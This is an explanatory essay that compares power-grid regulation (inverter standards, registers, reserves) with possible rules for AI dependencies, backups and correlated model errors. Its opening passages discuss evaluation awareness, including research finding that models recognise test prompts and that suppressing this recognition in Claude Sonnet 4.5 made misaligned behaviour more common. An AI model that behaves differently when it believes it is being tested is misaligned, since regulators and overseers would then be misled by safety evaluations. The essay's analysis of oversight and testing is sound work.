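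Engineers have deliberately designed products to behave differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI regulator could likewise compare test results with records of real use, as grid engineers do to validate their models. But it would need access to those records, many of which contain private conversations.

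Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, offers another check. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale as Needham's. That is well above chance but much too unreliable for judging a single conversation. The result also shows only that the information is present inside the model. The probe may be responding to differences in wording that don't affect what the model does.

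Changing a model's internal activity is more informative than reading it. When Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising that it was being tested, misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some cases. This result gives a regulator a concrete reason to put less trust in a test that finds no misbehaviour. But no current method can list a model's goals or show that it has no unauthorised ones, so interpretability cannot yet predict an AI system's behaviour the way the power-flow equation predicts the grid's.

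### Power plants run by software

A growing share of the grid's equipment is also hard to predict. A conventional generator has a heavy rotor that turns in step with the grid, and its response to a fault depends largely on mechanics. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to alternating current. The inverter's software determines how the plant reacts to a fault, and the manufacturer usually keeps the code secret. FERC notes in its 2026 order that most of these plants react almost instantly to changes on the grid, and that some are configured or programmed in ways that make them cut their output or disconnect during a disturbance.

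This happened near Odessa, Texas, in May 2021 and again in June 2022. Both times, an ordinary short circuit caused solar farms over a wide area to cut their output, even though protection equipment cleared the fault normally. Their output fell by more than 1,100 megawatts in 2021 and about 1,700 in 2022.

The problem was hard to fix at one farm, which ERCOT (2022), the operator of most of the Texas grid, labels Plant B. The farm lost 150 megawatts in 2021 because its inverters fell out of sync with the grid's cycle. Engineers disabled the protective function that had tripped, but in 2022 the farm lost 133 megawatts because a different function reacted to a sudden jump in the cycle's timing. They then disabled that function too and relaxed several other settings.

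Planners got little warning from the models that plant owners had submitted. *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, published by ESIG, an association of grid specialists, reports that neither the models nor the reliability studies adequately captured how the affected plants would behave in a disturbance. NERC had found similar inaccuracies after many other events. The equations for the power lines were correct, but planners were combining them with inaccurate models of the plants.

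In October 2023 FERC responded with Order 901, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources*, which directs NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance. FERC pointed out that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016.

The central performance standard is PRC-029-1, which FERC approved in July 2025. It requires a plant to stay connected and keep operating through a disturbance, which is called "ride-through". FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) explains that the standard sets how far voltage and frequency may deviate, and for how long, before a plant may disconnect. A plant must also ride through up to four voltage deviations within 10 seconds.

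The draft standard failed its third industry ballot, so NERC used a special procedure. NERC also dropped the idea of exceeding an existing voluntary standard after companies objected. Older plants can claim an exemption from the parts their hardware cannot meet, which lasts until they replace that hardware.

The other standards are at different stages. The dates below come from FERC's orders, Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) and Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*. Coyne and Henry both work at Texas RE.

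| Standard | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-028-1 | Install recorders that capture a plant's behaviour in disturbances | In effect since April 2025; existing plants have until January 2030 |
| PRC-029-1 | Ride through disturbances | Design rules apply from 1 October 2026 to larger plants and from January 2027 to smaller ones |
| PRC-030-1 | Investigate and correct unexpected changes in output | Applies from the same dates as PRC-029-1's design rules |
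| MOD-026-2 | Verify and validate models of individual plants | In effect since April 2026; most duties start in April 2029 |
| MOD-033-3 | Compare the model of the whole grid with real behaviour | Approved in February 2026 |
| TPL-001-6 and related drafts | Account for these plants in planning and operational studies | Industry ballots in July and August 2026; due at FERC by 4 November 2026 |

NERC is already revising PRC-029-1 to consider plants connected by direct-current lines and projects that take many years to build. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) lists a vote on the new version for 3 to 13 July 2026.

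Coyne distinguishes two kinds of evidence that plant owners must provide for PRC-029-1. Evidence about a plant's design can consist of simulations and settings, and larger plants must have it now. Evidence about its operation must come from recordings of actual disturbances, so owners can't provide it until their plants have recorders, in some cases not until 2030. For several years, regulators will rely partly on design evidence, the kind that proved misleading at Odessa.

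The rules for checking plant models also have gaps. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025) says that a plant's model settings have to match the installed equipment only where the owner can confirm them. Owners of some older plants also don't have to supply the most detailed type of model if the manufacturer no longer supports it. Several grid operators objected that they could not assess their systems accurately without these models. NERC replied that owners would have to build them by deliberately stressing their plants, which could endanger the grid, and FERC agreed.

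All this makes the difference from AI smaller, but it is still large. An inverter responds to a few measurable quantities, such as voltage and frequency, and engineers agree on what it should do. When Plant B failed, they could identify and disable the function that tripped it. If a language model leaves a drug out of a triage note, usually no single setting caused the omission.

### What a regulator can require

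PRC-029-1 takes the simplest approach by requiring an outcome and letting companies decide how to achieve it. The regulator needs a clear definition of failure and measurements from real use. A rule that triage notes must be available again within 15 minutes of an outage would work well, as would a limit on drug omissions with regular sample checks. Outcome rules work poorly for rare disasters, because the first evidence of a violation may be the disaster itself. They are also weak against misaligned conduct that a system conceals.

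A regulator can instead prescribe a method, such as a particular set of tests or, on the grid, a comparison of models with measurements every 24 months. The evidence is then a record that the company followed the steps. Auditors can check this easily, but a company can follow every step and still release an unsafe system. AI testing methods also go out of date quickly. If a rule had required testers to track evaluation awareness by counting a model's remarks about tests, Opus 4.6 would have looked like an improvement on Opus 4.5.

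Under the third approach, the developer must submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The developer makes one main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. British regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

For the triage system, the main claim might be that it will not make urgent patients wait dangerously long. The developer and hospital could support this with records of rehearsals using paper forms, a check of 3,000 notes that found no omissions, and audits showing that nurses consult the medication record. They could also show that the software cannot reorder the queue without a nurse's approval. That last piece of evidence is useful against misaligned conduct because it shows what the system can do, so nobody has to predict what it will try.

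Where no standard test exists, a safety case suits AI better than the other approaches, but it lets the developer choose the argument and most of the evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

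Safety cases therefore need independent reviewers with the skill and access to challenge them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The lowest matches best current practice and relies more than the others on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, a regulator that accepts an AI safety case has to take some of the developer's evidence on trust.

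## Finding out who depends on which AI system

A hospital can't rehearse losing an AI provider unless it knows which of its services use that provider. A regulator needs the same information for a whole country, or it can't tell whether a faulty model will affect one hospital or five hundred. Grid regulators get the equivalent information about electricity from registers, diagrams and meters, which work because the grid's components can be listed and its network has a boundary.

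### What a grid operator can see

Anyone joining a high-voltage grid needs a physical connection, and the owner of the line at the other end knows about it. NERC's register records which companies own and run the equipment. Each operator also keeps a diagram of its major lines, transformers and circuit breakers, and meters report their condition every few seconds. An organisation called a reliability coordinator oversees the operators across a whole region and can order the companies in it to act.

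The meters also help operators find mistakes in the diagram. Suppose 900 megawatts enter a substation, 500 leave on a line and local customers use 300. That leaves 100 megawatts unaccounted for, so either a meter is wrong or the diagram lacks a connection. Software called a state estimator makes this comparison across the whole network by finding the voltages and phase angles that best fit all the readings.

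Grid operators can still lose an accurate view of their network. On 14 August 2003, the coordinator responsible for FirstEnergy's area was using a state estimator whose model showed an Indiana line in service when it was not. The results did not match the readings, so an analyst found and corrected the error, but then forgot to switch the automatic runs back on. A second line with the wrong status caused further problems. According to the Task Force, the software was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

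Regulators partly choose where the grid they oversee ends. NERC generally covers lines at 100 kilovolts and above, not the local lines that serve homes. Millions of rooftop solar panels connect to local lines, and in 2025 Spain's grid operators could not see most of the panels in their country. NERC now plans to register data centres too.

The boundary between the power grid and the gas supply is also unclear. During a severe freeze in February 2021, Texas utilities disconnected some gas wells and processing plants along with other customers. This reduced the fuel reaching gas-fired power stations and worsened the electricity shortage. Many owners had never applied for the exemption that would have kept their sites connected.

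Even so, a grid operator starts with a definite network, though its boundaries are open to argument. An AI regulator has no such network, and no equivalent of the missing 100 megawatts to reveal an unrecorded dependency. The nearest substitute is for an auditor to compare a bank's list of AI suppliers with its invoices, but free services and downloaded models may not generate invoices.

### Following one AI dependency

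Suppose a bank buys software that sorts customer complaints. The vendor sends each complaint to a reseller, a company that offers access to several developers' models through one connection. The reseller passes the complaint to a language model running in a cloud company's data centre, and the answer comes back the same way.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
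| Bank | The vendor's name and the terms of the contract | Which model reads the complaints, or that a language model reads them at all |
| Software vendor | The bank and the reseller | Where the model runs, and which model answers if the reseller switches between several |
| Reseller | The vendor's account, the model and the cloud company | The vendor's customers and how much they rely on the answers |
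| Cloud company | The reseller's account and the amount of computing it uses | The vendor and the bank |
| Model developer | The cloud company that offers its model | Almost everyone further along the chain |

No one knows the whole supply chain, even though someone knows each link. If the first three companies each had an independent 80% chance of correctly naming their supplier, a regulator could trace the full chain only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

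Buying AI through vendors can hide concentration. Ten banks could buy from ten vendors that all use the same model, and a regulator who saw only the banks' contracts would count ten separate suppliers. The model a bank depends on can also change during the day if its vendor sends requests to whichever model is cheapest.

Some links involve no contract with a supplier at all:

- Employees use AI on their own accounts. A bank can block a chatbot on its office computers, but it can't see a clerk typing a customer's letter into a phone.
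- Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it privately. Download counts are a poor guide to use, since one copy might serve 10,000 employees while a hundred others sit unused.
- Companies often train an open-weight model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and give the result a new name. A fault in the original may remain in the new version, but users of the new version may not know where it came from.
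- A developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model may pick up some of the old one's mistakes, even though it shares no weights, supplier or data centre with it.

### How concentrated the known dependencies are

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a survey of 196 firms that two British financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in October 2026. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

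A few suppliers account for most of the relationships that firms reported. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts the share of the three largest cloud providers at 79% and that of the three largest model-access providers at 54%. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the shares were 73% and 44%. Only a minority of firms in the 2026 survey had tested their plans for leaving a provider.

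Concentration is probably high, but the exact size of the increase is less certain. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. Most of the detailed 2026 findings come from only 105 firms and don't represent the whole sector.

The percentages also count relationships without measuring how much firms rely on them. A bank might use one model for a staff chatbot and another for all its loan decisions, and both would count equally. Firms also have to answer questions about systems they do not understand well. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of AI systems they built themselves, but only 24% had it for systems they bought. Most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. If some of them named a software vendor without knowing whose model it used, the true concentration among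 models could be higher.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an international survey, found a similar pattern. Among financial companies, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, had reached 15%. These figures add up to more than 100% because many companies use several developers' models. Those companies may have alternatives ready, or they may just use different models for different jobs.

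*SoK* notes that the evidence is thinner for infrastructure. A regulator of hospitals or water companies would probably have to start by asking the questions that financial regulators have asked since 2022.

### How the EU and the UK track critical suppliers

The closest thing AI has to a grid register comes from EU financial rules that were not written specifically for AI. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). The register lists each supplier, the service it provides and the business functions that depend on that service. For critical functions, companies must also list the subcontractors that underpin the service and give each one's position in the supply chain.

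That last requirement is the most useful one to copy. In the complaints example, the bank would have to ask its vendor about the reseller and the cloud company if it classed complaint handling as critical. But the register covers services under contract, so it would omit an employee's private chatbot account and an open-weight model that the bank had downloaded and ran itself.

European regulators use the registers to choose which suppliers to oversee directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process. Regulators collect the registers, then assess how important each supplier is to the financial system, which critical functions it supports and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers they judge critical can object before the decision becomes final.

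The EU's first list of critical ICT providers, published on 18 November 2025, names 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* says they include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The number was still 19 in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

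On the day the EU published its list of critical technology providers, an outage at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. Neither Cloudflare nor OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was on the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) suggests that regulators could watch suppliers further up the chain by examining how the listed companies subcontract. That would help only where a supplier serves a listed company, so it would not cover Cloudflare's service to OpenAI.

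Britain's critical third parties regime starts with the supplier. The Treasury designates companies whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as the first four. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can demand information from them, assess their resilience and enforce rules.

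Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. The list still includes no company whose main business is developing AI models. Google and Microsoft develop models, but the regime covers only services that are important to the whole financial system, so designation does not automatically bring those models under oversight.

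In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on. After the first designations, the committee said the government may later need to add specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

Designating OpenAI or Anthropic as a critical third party would do more about outages than about errors in how their models behave. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of services, so a model that answered every request on time but misread complaints might cause no obvious breach. Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers, but most know little about how those suppliers' models work.

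### Where to draw the boundary

A regulator cannot register everyone who uses AI, so it needs a rule for deciding whom to include. One test case is a bank that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own computers to help decide who gets a loan.

Many proposals set thresholds by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Thomas would require any organisation maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to join his proposed self-regulatory body. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same figure but also requires the developer to have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

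Engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of weights in a model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about one-sixteenth of the threshold, yet such a model could easily be good enough for a bank to rely on. ARI concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of capability and wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly. But even a perfect measure of capability would identify powerful models rather than widely used ones. That may suit ARI and Thomas, who are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, but it would leave out models like the one the bank relies on.

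A threshold based on the developer's revenue is easy to audit and spares small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a developer may earn nothing when someone downloads its model, so revenue is a poor guide to how many organisations depend on the model. In the test case, the threshold might cover the developer if it had other income, but it would not show regulators that the bank depends on the model.

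Cloud companies are few and already keep customer accounts. Thomas suggests banning cloud hosts and resellers from offering a foreign model until it passes the required tests. He would fund the industry body through a charge on computing providers, which would raise money even from private copies of models on rented machines, without anyone having to identify them. But the charge wouldn't produce a list of users, and a cloud company may not know what its customers run on the computers it rents out. The bank in the test case owns its machines, so rules for cloud companies wouldn't cover it.

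Thomas also proposes a public registry of approved open-weight models. Organisations could deploy only registered models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned them in ways that weakened safeguards or increased dangerous capabilities. If a regulator collected these declarations in one place, they could show who uses the models, which the registry alone would not. Thomas accepts that such rules would reach businesses more easily than individuals.

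Of these boundaries, only the one based on how important the use is reliably covers the bank. A financial regulator can require every bank to name the model behind its loan decisions, whether it rents the model, downloads it or builds it. The bank may still not know which older model's answers were used to train its model. A regulator also has less power over AI that people use outside the companies it supervises. According to The Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that AI tools offering general financial information are currently outside regulation altogether.

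The best starting point for resilience regulation is a list of important AI uses, such as lending and triage, with the chain of suppliers behind each. Training compute is still a reasonable basis for deciding which developers must test for dangerous capabilities.

### What an incomplete register can do

The power grid's approach to registration partly works for AI. For a service outage, a regulator needs to know each supplier in the chain. For a behavioural error, it also needs to know the model and version, since a fault may affect one version and not the next. For misaligned conduct, it needs to know what the system can access, such as customer accounts or payment systems. A register designed only for outages would probably leave out the model and version and what the system can access.

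Even a partial register would save time in an emergency. If a developer found that one version of its model misread drug doses, the regulator could warn every registered hospital that used that version, instead of asking every hospital to investigate. The register could also show where many organisations share a supplier, which would help the regulator choose where to inspect or rehearse first. It could not show that two hospitals are independent, because they might have a link that nobody recorded.

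A regulator could estimate how many AI uses are missing from its register by comparing the register with a second list. Suppose banks report 400 uses of a model, suppliers record 300, and 200 appear on both lists. The banks have reported two-thirds of the uses on the suppliers' list. If they have reported the same share of all uses, the total is about 600 (400 ÷ ⅔). The two lists together contain 500 different uses, so about 100 are missing from both. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations by counting how many animals they catch twice. The method works only if appearing on one list does not make a use more likely to appear on the other. Private copies and employees' personal accounts would tend to be missing from both lists, so the true total would probably be higher than 600.

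## Providing backups that do not fail together

Once a hospital knows which AI system it depends on, it can arrange a backup. NERC's standards determine how much reserve capacity grid operators must keep. An AI version of this rule must require backups that still work when the main system fails.

### How the grid sizes its reserves

A balancing authority matches electricity supply and demand in its part of the grid. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, which FERC approved in 2018 as BAL-002-3, requires each authority to identify its most severe single contingency, such as the loss of its largest power station, and to keep at least enough reserve to cover it. If the largest station produces 1,200 megawatts, the authority needs 1,200 megawatts that it can call on quickly.

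After a large loss, the authority has 15 minutes to recover its balance and another 90 minutes to rebuild its reserve. BAL-002-3 names these two periods without giving their lengths. The figures come from a petition NERC filed about an earlier version, and Knowt's *1.1 BAL-002 Disturbance Control Standard*, a set of study notes, gives the same figures.

This works because a megawatt from one power station can replace a megawatt from another without customers noticing, as long as the lines can carry it.

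It also works because most breakdowns are unrelated. Suppose each large station fails without warning four times a year. After one fails, the chance that a particular second station also fails within the next 105 minutes is about 1 in 1,250. Neighbouring authorities can also pool their reserves. If the largest stations of three authorities produce 1,000, 900 and 800 megawatts, they can share a reserve of 1,000 megawatts instead of keeping 2,700 in total.

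Power stations sometimes fail from a shared cause. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, the cold disabled gas, coal and wind generators over the same few days. NERC's standard waives its recovery deadline when several losses close together add up to more than the most severe single contingency. When FERC approved the previous version of the standard, it ordered NERC to study the risks of losses above that level. So even on the grid, the reserve rule mainly protects against one large failure at a time.

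### Backups for service outages

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) compiles outage records from AI companies' status pages up to August 2024. ChatGPT had 70 outages totalling 5,185 minutes in about 19 months, and Claude had 30 totalling 3,017 minutes in about 14 months. Most were partial, so only some users lost the service. Even counting partial outages as full ones, both services were available more than 99% of the time.

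Averages like these don't show the long outages that a hospital has to plan for. On 10 April 2024, users began reporting errors in ChatGPT at about 17:30, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. It identified the cause at 20:39 and had a fix in place within ten minutes. A grid operator can use its reserve before anyone knows why a power station failed. A hospital with a working backup could likewise have switched soon after the first errors and avoided most of the three-hour wait.

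Disruption seems to have increased since then. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which US user reports about an AI service exceeded ten times that service's median. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that the total across four services rose from 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But Ookla counted complaints rather than downtime, and a service with more users gets more complaints about the same fault, so the increase in outages may be smaller.

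Many of these failures start in the equipment and software around the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's services, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents involving language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 serious incidents and recommends switching automatically to a healthy system to recover quickly.

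Switching to a backup helps only if the backup does not rely on the part that broke. Chu and colleagues found that a failure in one service was more likely to affect the company's other services at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Rival companies can also share a supplier. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the addressing system for an Amazon Web Services database in Virginia disrupted many websites and apps, including the AI search service Perplexity. The Cloudflare outage four weeks later affected both ChatGPT and Claude, so a customer using one as the backup for the other could have lost both.

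On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). The OECD used AI to write this summary, and it doesn't give a cause. If a shared supplier failed, customers need backups that use separate suppliers. If users switching from one failed service overloaded the next, separate suppliers would not have helped, and the providers need more spare capacity.

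Suppose three providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests, and each has spare capacity equal to a fifth of its normal traffic. If the largest fails and its requests shift to the other two, they can take on only another 10% of all requests, leaving four-fifths of the displaced requests unserved.

Keeping enough reserve to replace the grid's largest power station is affordable because that station usually supplies only a small share of demand. Under the same rule, these three providers would need enough idle computing capacity to replace half the market. A cheaper option is to guarantee capacity only for critical users. A hospital could pay a second provider to hold a fixed amount for it, much as an authority contracts for reserve power. A regulator could check that the provider had not promised the same capacity to several customers who would need it at once.

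Even with enough capacity, switching models changes how a service behaves. The hospital may have spent months adjusting its instructions until the first model reliably put drug warnings at the top of each triage note. The second model might put them at the bottom, use "urgent" more freely or produce a format that the hospital's software cannot read. The hospital has to test its backup on the same kinds of notes as the main system. It could also send the backup a small share of ordinary work every day, so staff find these problems before an emergency.

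### Why three models can be little better than one

One common proposal for catching errors that nobody would otherwise notice is to run several models on every case and compare their answers. The protection this gives depends on how often the models fail together.

Suppose three models each leave an important drug out of 5% of triage notes. If their errors are independent, all three omit it in one case in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125).

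Now suppose that 30% of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as an abbreviation that all three misread. This cause affects 1.5% of notes (30% of 5%), and all three models fail on every one of them. Each model also makes independent errors on about 3.5% of notes, but these rarely coincide. If p is each model's error rate and β is the share of its errors with a common cause, then:

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.015 + 0.00004 ≈ 1.5%

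That is about 120 times as often as if the models failed independently. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model and use it for backup equipment, for example in nuclear plants. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps. Ten models would still all fail together on 1.5% of notes. Reducing the shared causes helps much more. If only 3% of errors had a common cause, all three models would fail together on about 0.16% of notes.

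The extra models still help. In the 30% example, a majority vote would be wrong on about 1.9% of notes, compared with 5% for a single model. The danger is that the hospital believes the figure of one in 8,000 and tells its nurses to stop checking.

### How often models fail together

The 30% in this example is invented, but there is good evidence that real systems share many of their errors. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. They ran every version on a million test inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate programmers can misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way or find the same part of a problem difficult.

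*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. On average, a program had a 0.88 chance of passing every test for a problem. Combining three programs by majority vote raised this to 0.90, achieving only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three programs came from one model, the figure was 27%. Changing how the prompt was written made almost no difference.

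Programs were more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed. The hospital's backups would then be least independent in the unusual cases where it most needs them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment by Ron and colleagues, in which voting among three AI-written versions reduced average failures from about 387 to 131.

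These experiments mostly concern whether programs fail on the same input. Cross-checking also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. Suppose one model leaves a blood thinner out of a note, and a second model lists it but leaves out an allergy. Both notes are wrong, but they differ, so comparing them would prompt a nurse to check. If both models omit the blood thinner and their notes otherwise match, the comparison shows no difference, and the nurse may trust the note more because two systems produced it.

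Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this second kind of failure happens. They took pairs of models, picked out the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
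|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but more accurate models also tended to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the AI company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

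The comparison with random choice probably overstates how similar the models are. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models will often choose the same one. This matters for explaining why models agree, but it doesn't help the hospital, because a cross-check misses an error that every model makes, whatever the cause.

The same problem arises when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. A developer who uses one model to grade another's safety tests could therefore miss errors that both models make.

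Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). This shows how little an applicant may gain by applying to more employers. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% figure is not purely a measure of error.

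The evidence conflicts on whether better models are more alike. In the programming experiment, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The studies may disagree because Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. The tasks also differed, and most of the models in the programming experiment were small or old by 2026 standards. A regulator should not assume that newer models will be either more or less independent.

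The correlations look even stronger in forecasting, but they are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation of errors between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but excluding the 27.1% of questions that Spiro flagged as likely cases left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

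Part of the correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads have identical errors on every toss, even though neither has made a mistake. The figures are good evidence that asking a second model adds little information, but they do not show that three-quarters of the models' mistakes have a common cause.

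### Choosing a different kind of backup

Buying from a second provider is usually a sensible defence against outages, but a much weaker one against shared errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same older models and test against the same benchmarks.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically why shared data is a problem. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and developers train three models on the same 1,000 patient records. There is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the records include no one with the condition, in which case all three models may fail on it. If each model is trained on its own random set of 1,000 records, the chance that all three sets miss the condition falls to about 5% (0.37³). Retraining on the same records cannot supply the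 missing patients. This is a simplified picture of training, but it suggests that separate data can matter more than separate developers.

A different kind of method may be a better backup than a second language model. For example, ordinary software could compare each triage note with the pharmacy's list of the patient's drugs. An unusual phrase that confuses the language model would not affect this check. The check would fail if the pharmacy's list were out of date, but that has little to do with how the language model reads a note. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites earlier theory that two methods can fail together even less often than independent ones if each is strongest where the other is weakest. However, the software covers only errors its designers anticipated, such as a missing drug, so it would not catch a misleading description of chest pain.

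The third choice is to make sure people can still do the work without AI, using the paper forms. A nurse who examines the patient has information that no model reading the record has. A nurse who only reads the AI's note is a much weaker check, because the nurse may also miss anything the note leaves out.

Spiro's results partly support human backups. On the same 568 questions, the combined forecast of people on the forecasting site Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. But many practised forecasters working together are very different from one nurse on a busy night. People also share some of the models' biases, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, the pattern of human errors across five subject areas closely resembled that of the models, though five areas are too few to prove much.

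Using people as a backup for AI requires having extra staff available. Suppose 20 patients arrive at a hospital each hour, and a nurse needs one minute to check an AI note or six minutes to write one by hand. When the AI fails, the work rises from 20 to 120 minutes an hour, so the hospital needs nearly two extra nurses. A rule modelled on NERC's could require the hospital to identify its most demanding AI failure, keep enough trained staff within reach to cover it, and show in rehearsals that they can take over within a fixed time.

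It also has to keep their skills from fading. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Still, it gives hospitals a reason to have staff do some of the work unaided every week, even if this takes longer.

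| Backup | Service outage | Behavioural error |
|---|---|---|
| Second model from the same provider | Helps if the fault is confined to one model | Weak, because the models share many errors |
| Model from another provider | Good if it has separate suppliers and guaranteed capacity | Helps somewhat, but much less than independence would |
| Different method, such as a check against pharmacy records | Can keep one narrow task going | Strong for the errors it covers |
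| Trained staff with paper forms | Good but slow, and needs extra people | Good if staff examine the patient instead of relying on the AI's note |

None of these experiments measured whether different models engage in misaligned conduct together. They used questions or tasks with known answers, where each model was presumably trying to succeed. A regulator therefore cannot use their figures to judge how safe it is to have one AI system watch another for unauthorised goals.

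### Measuring whether backups are independent

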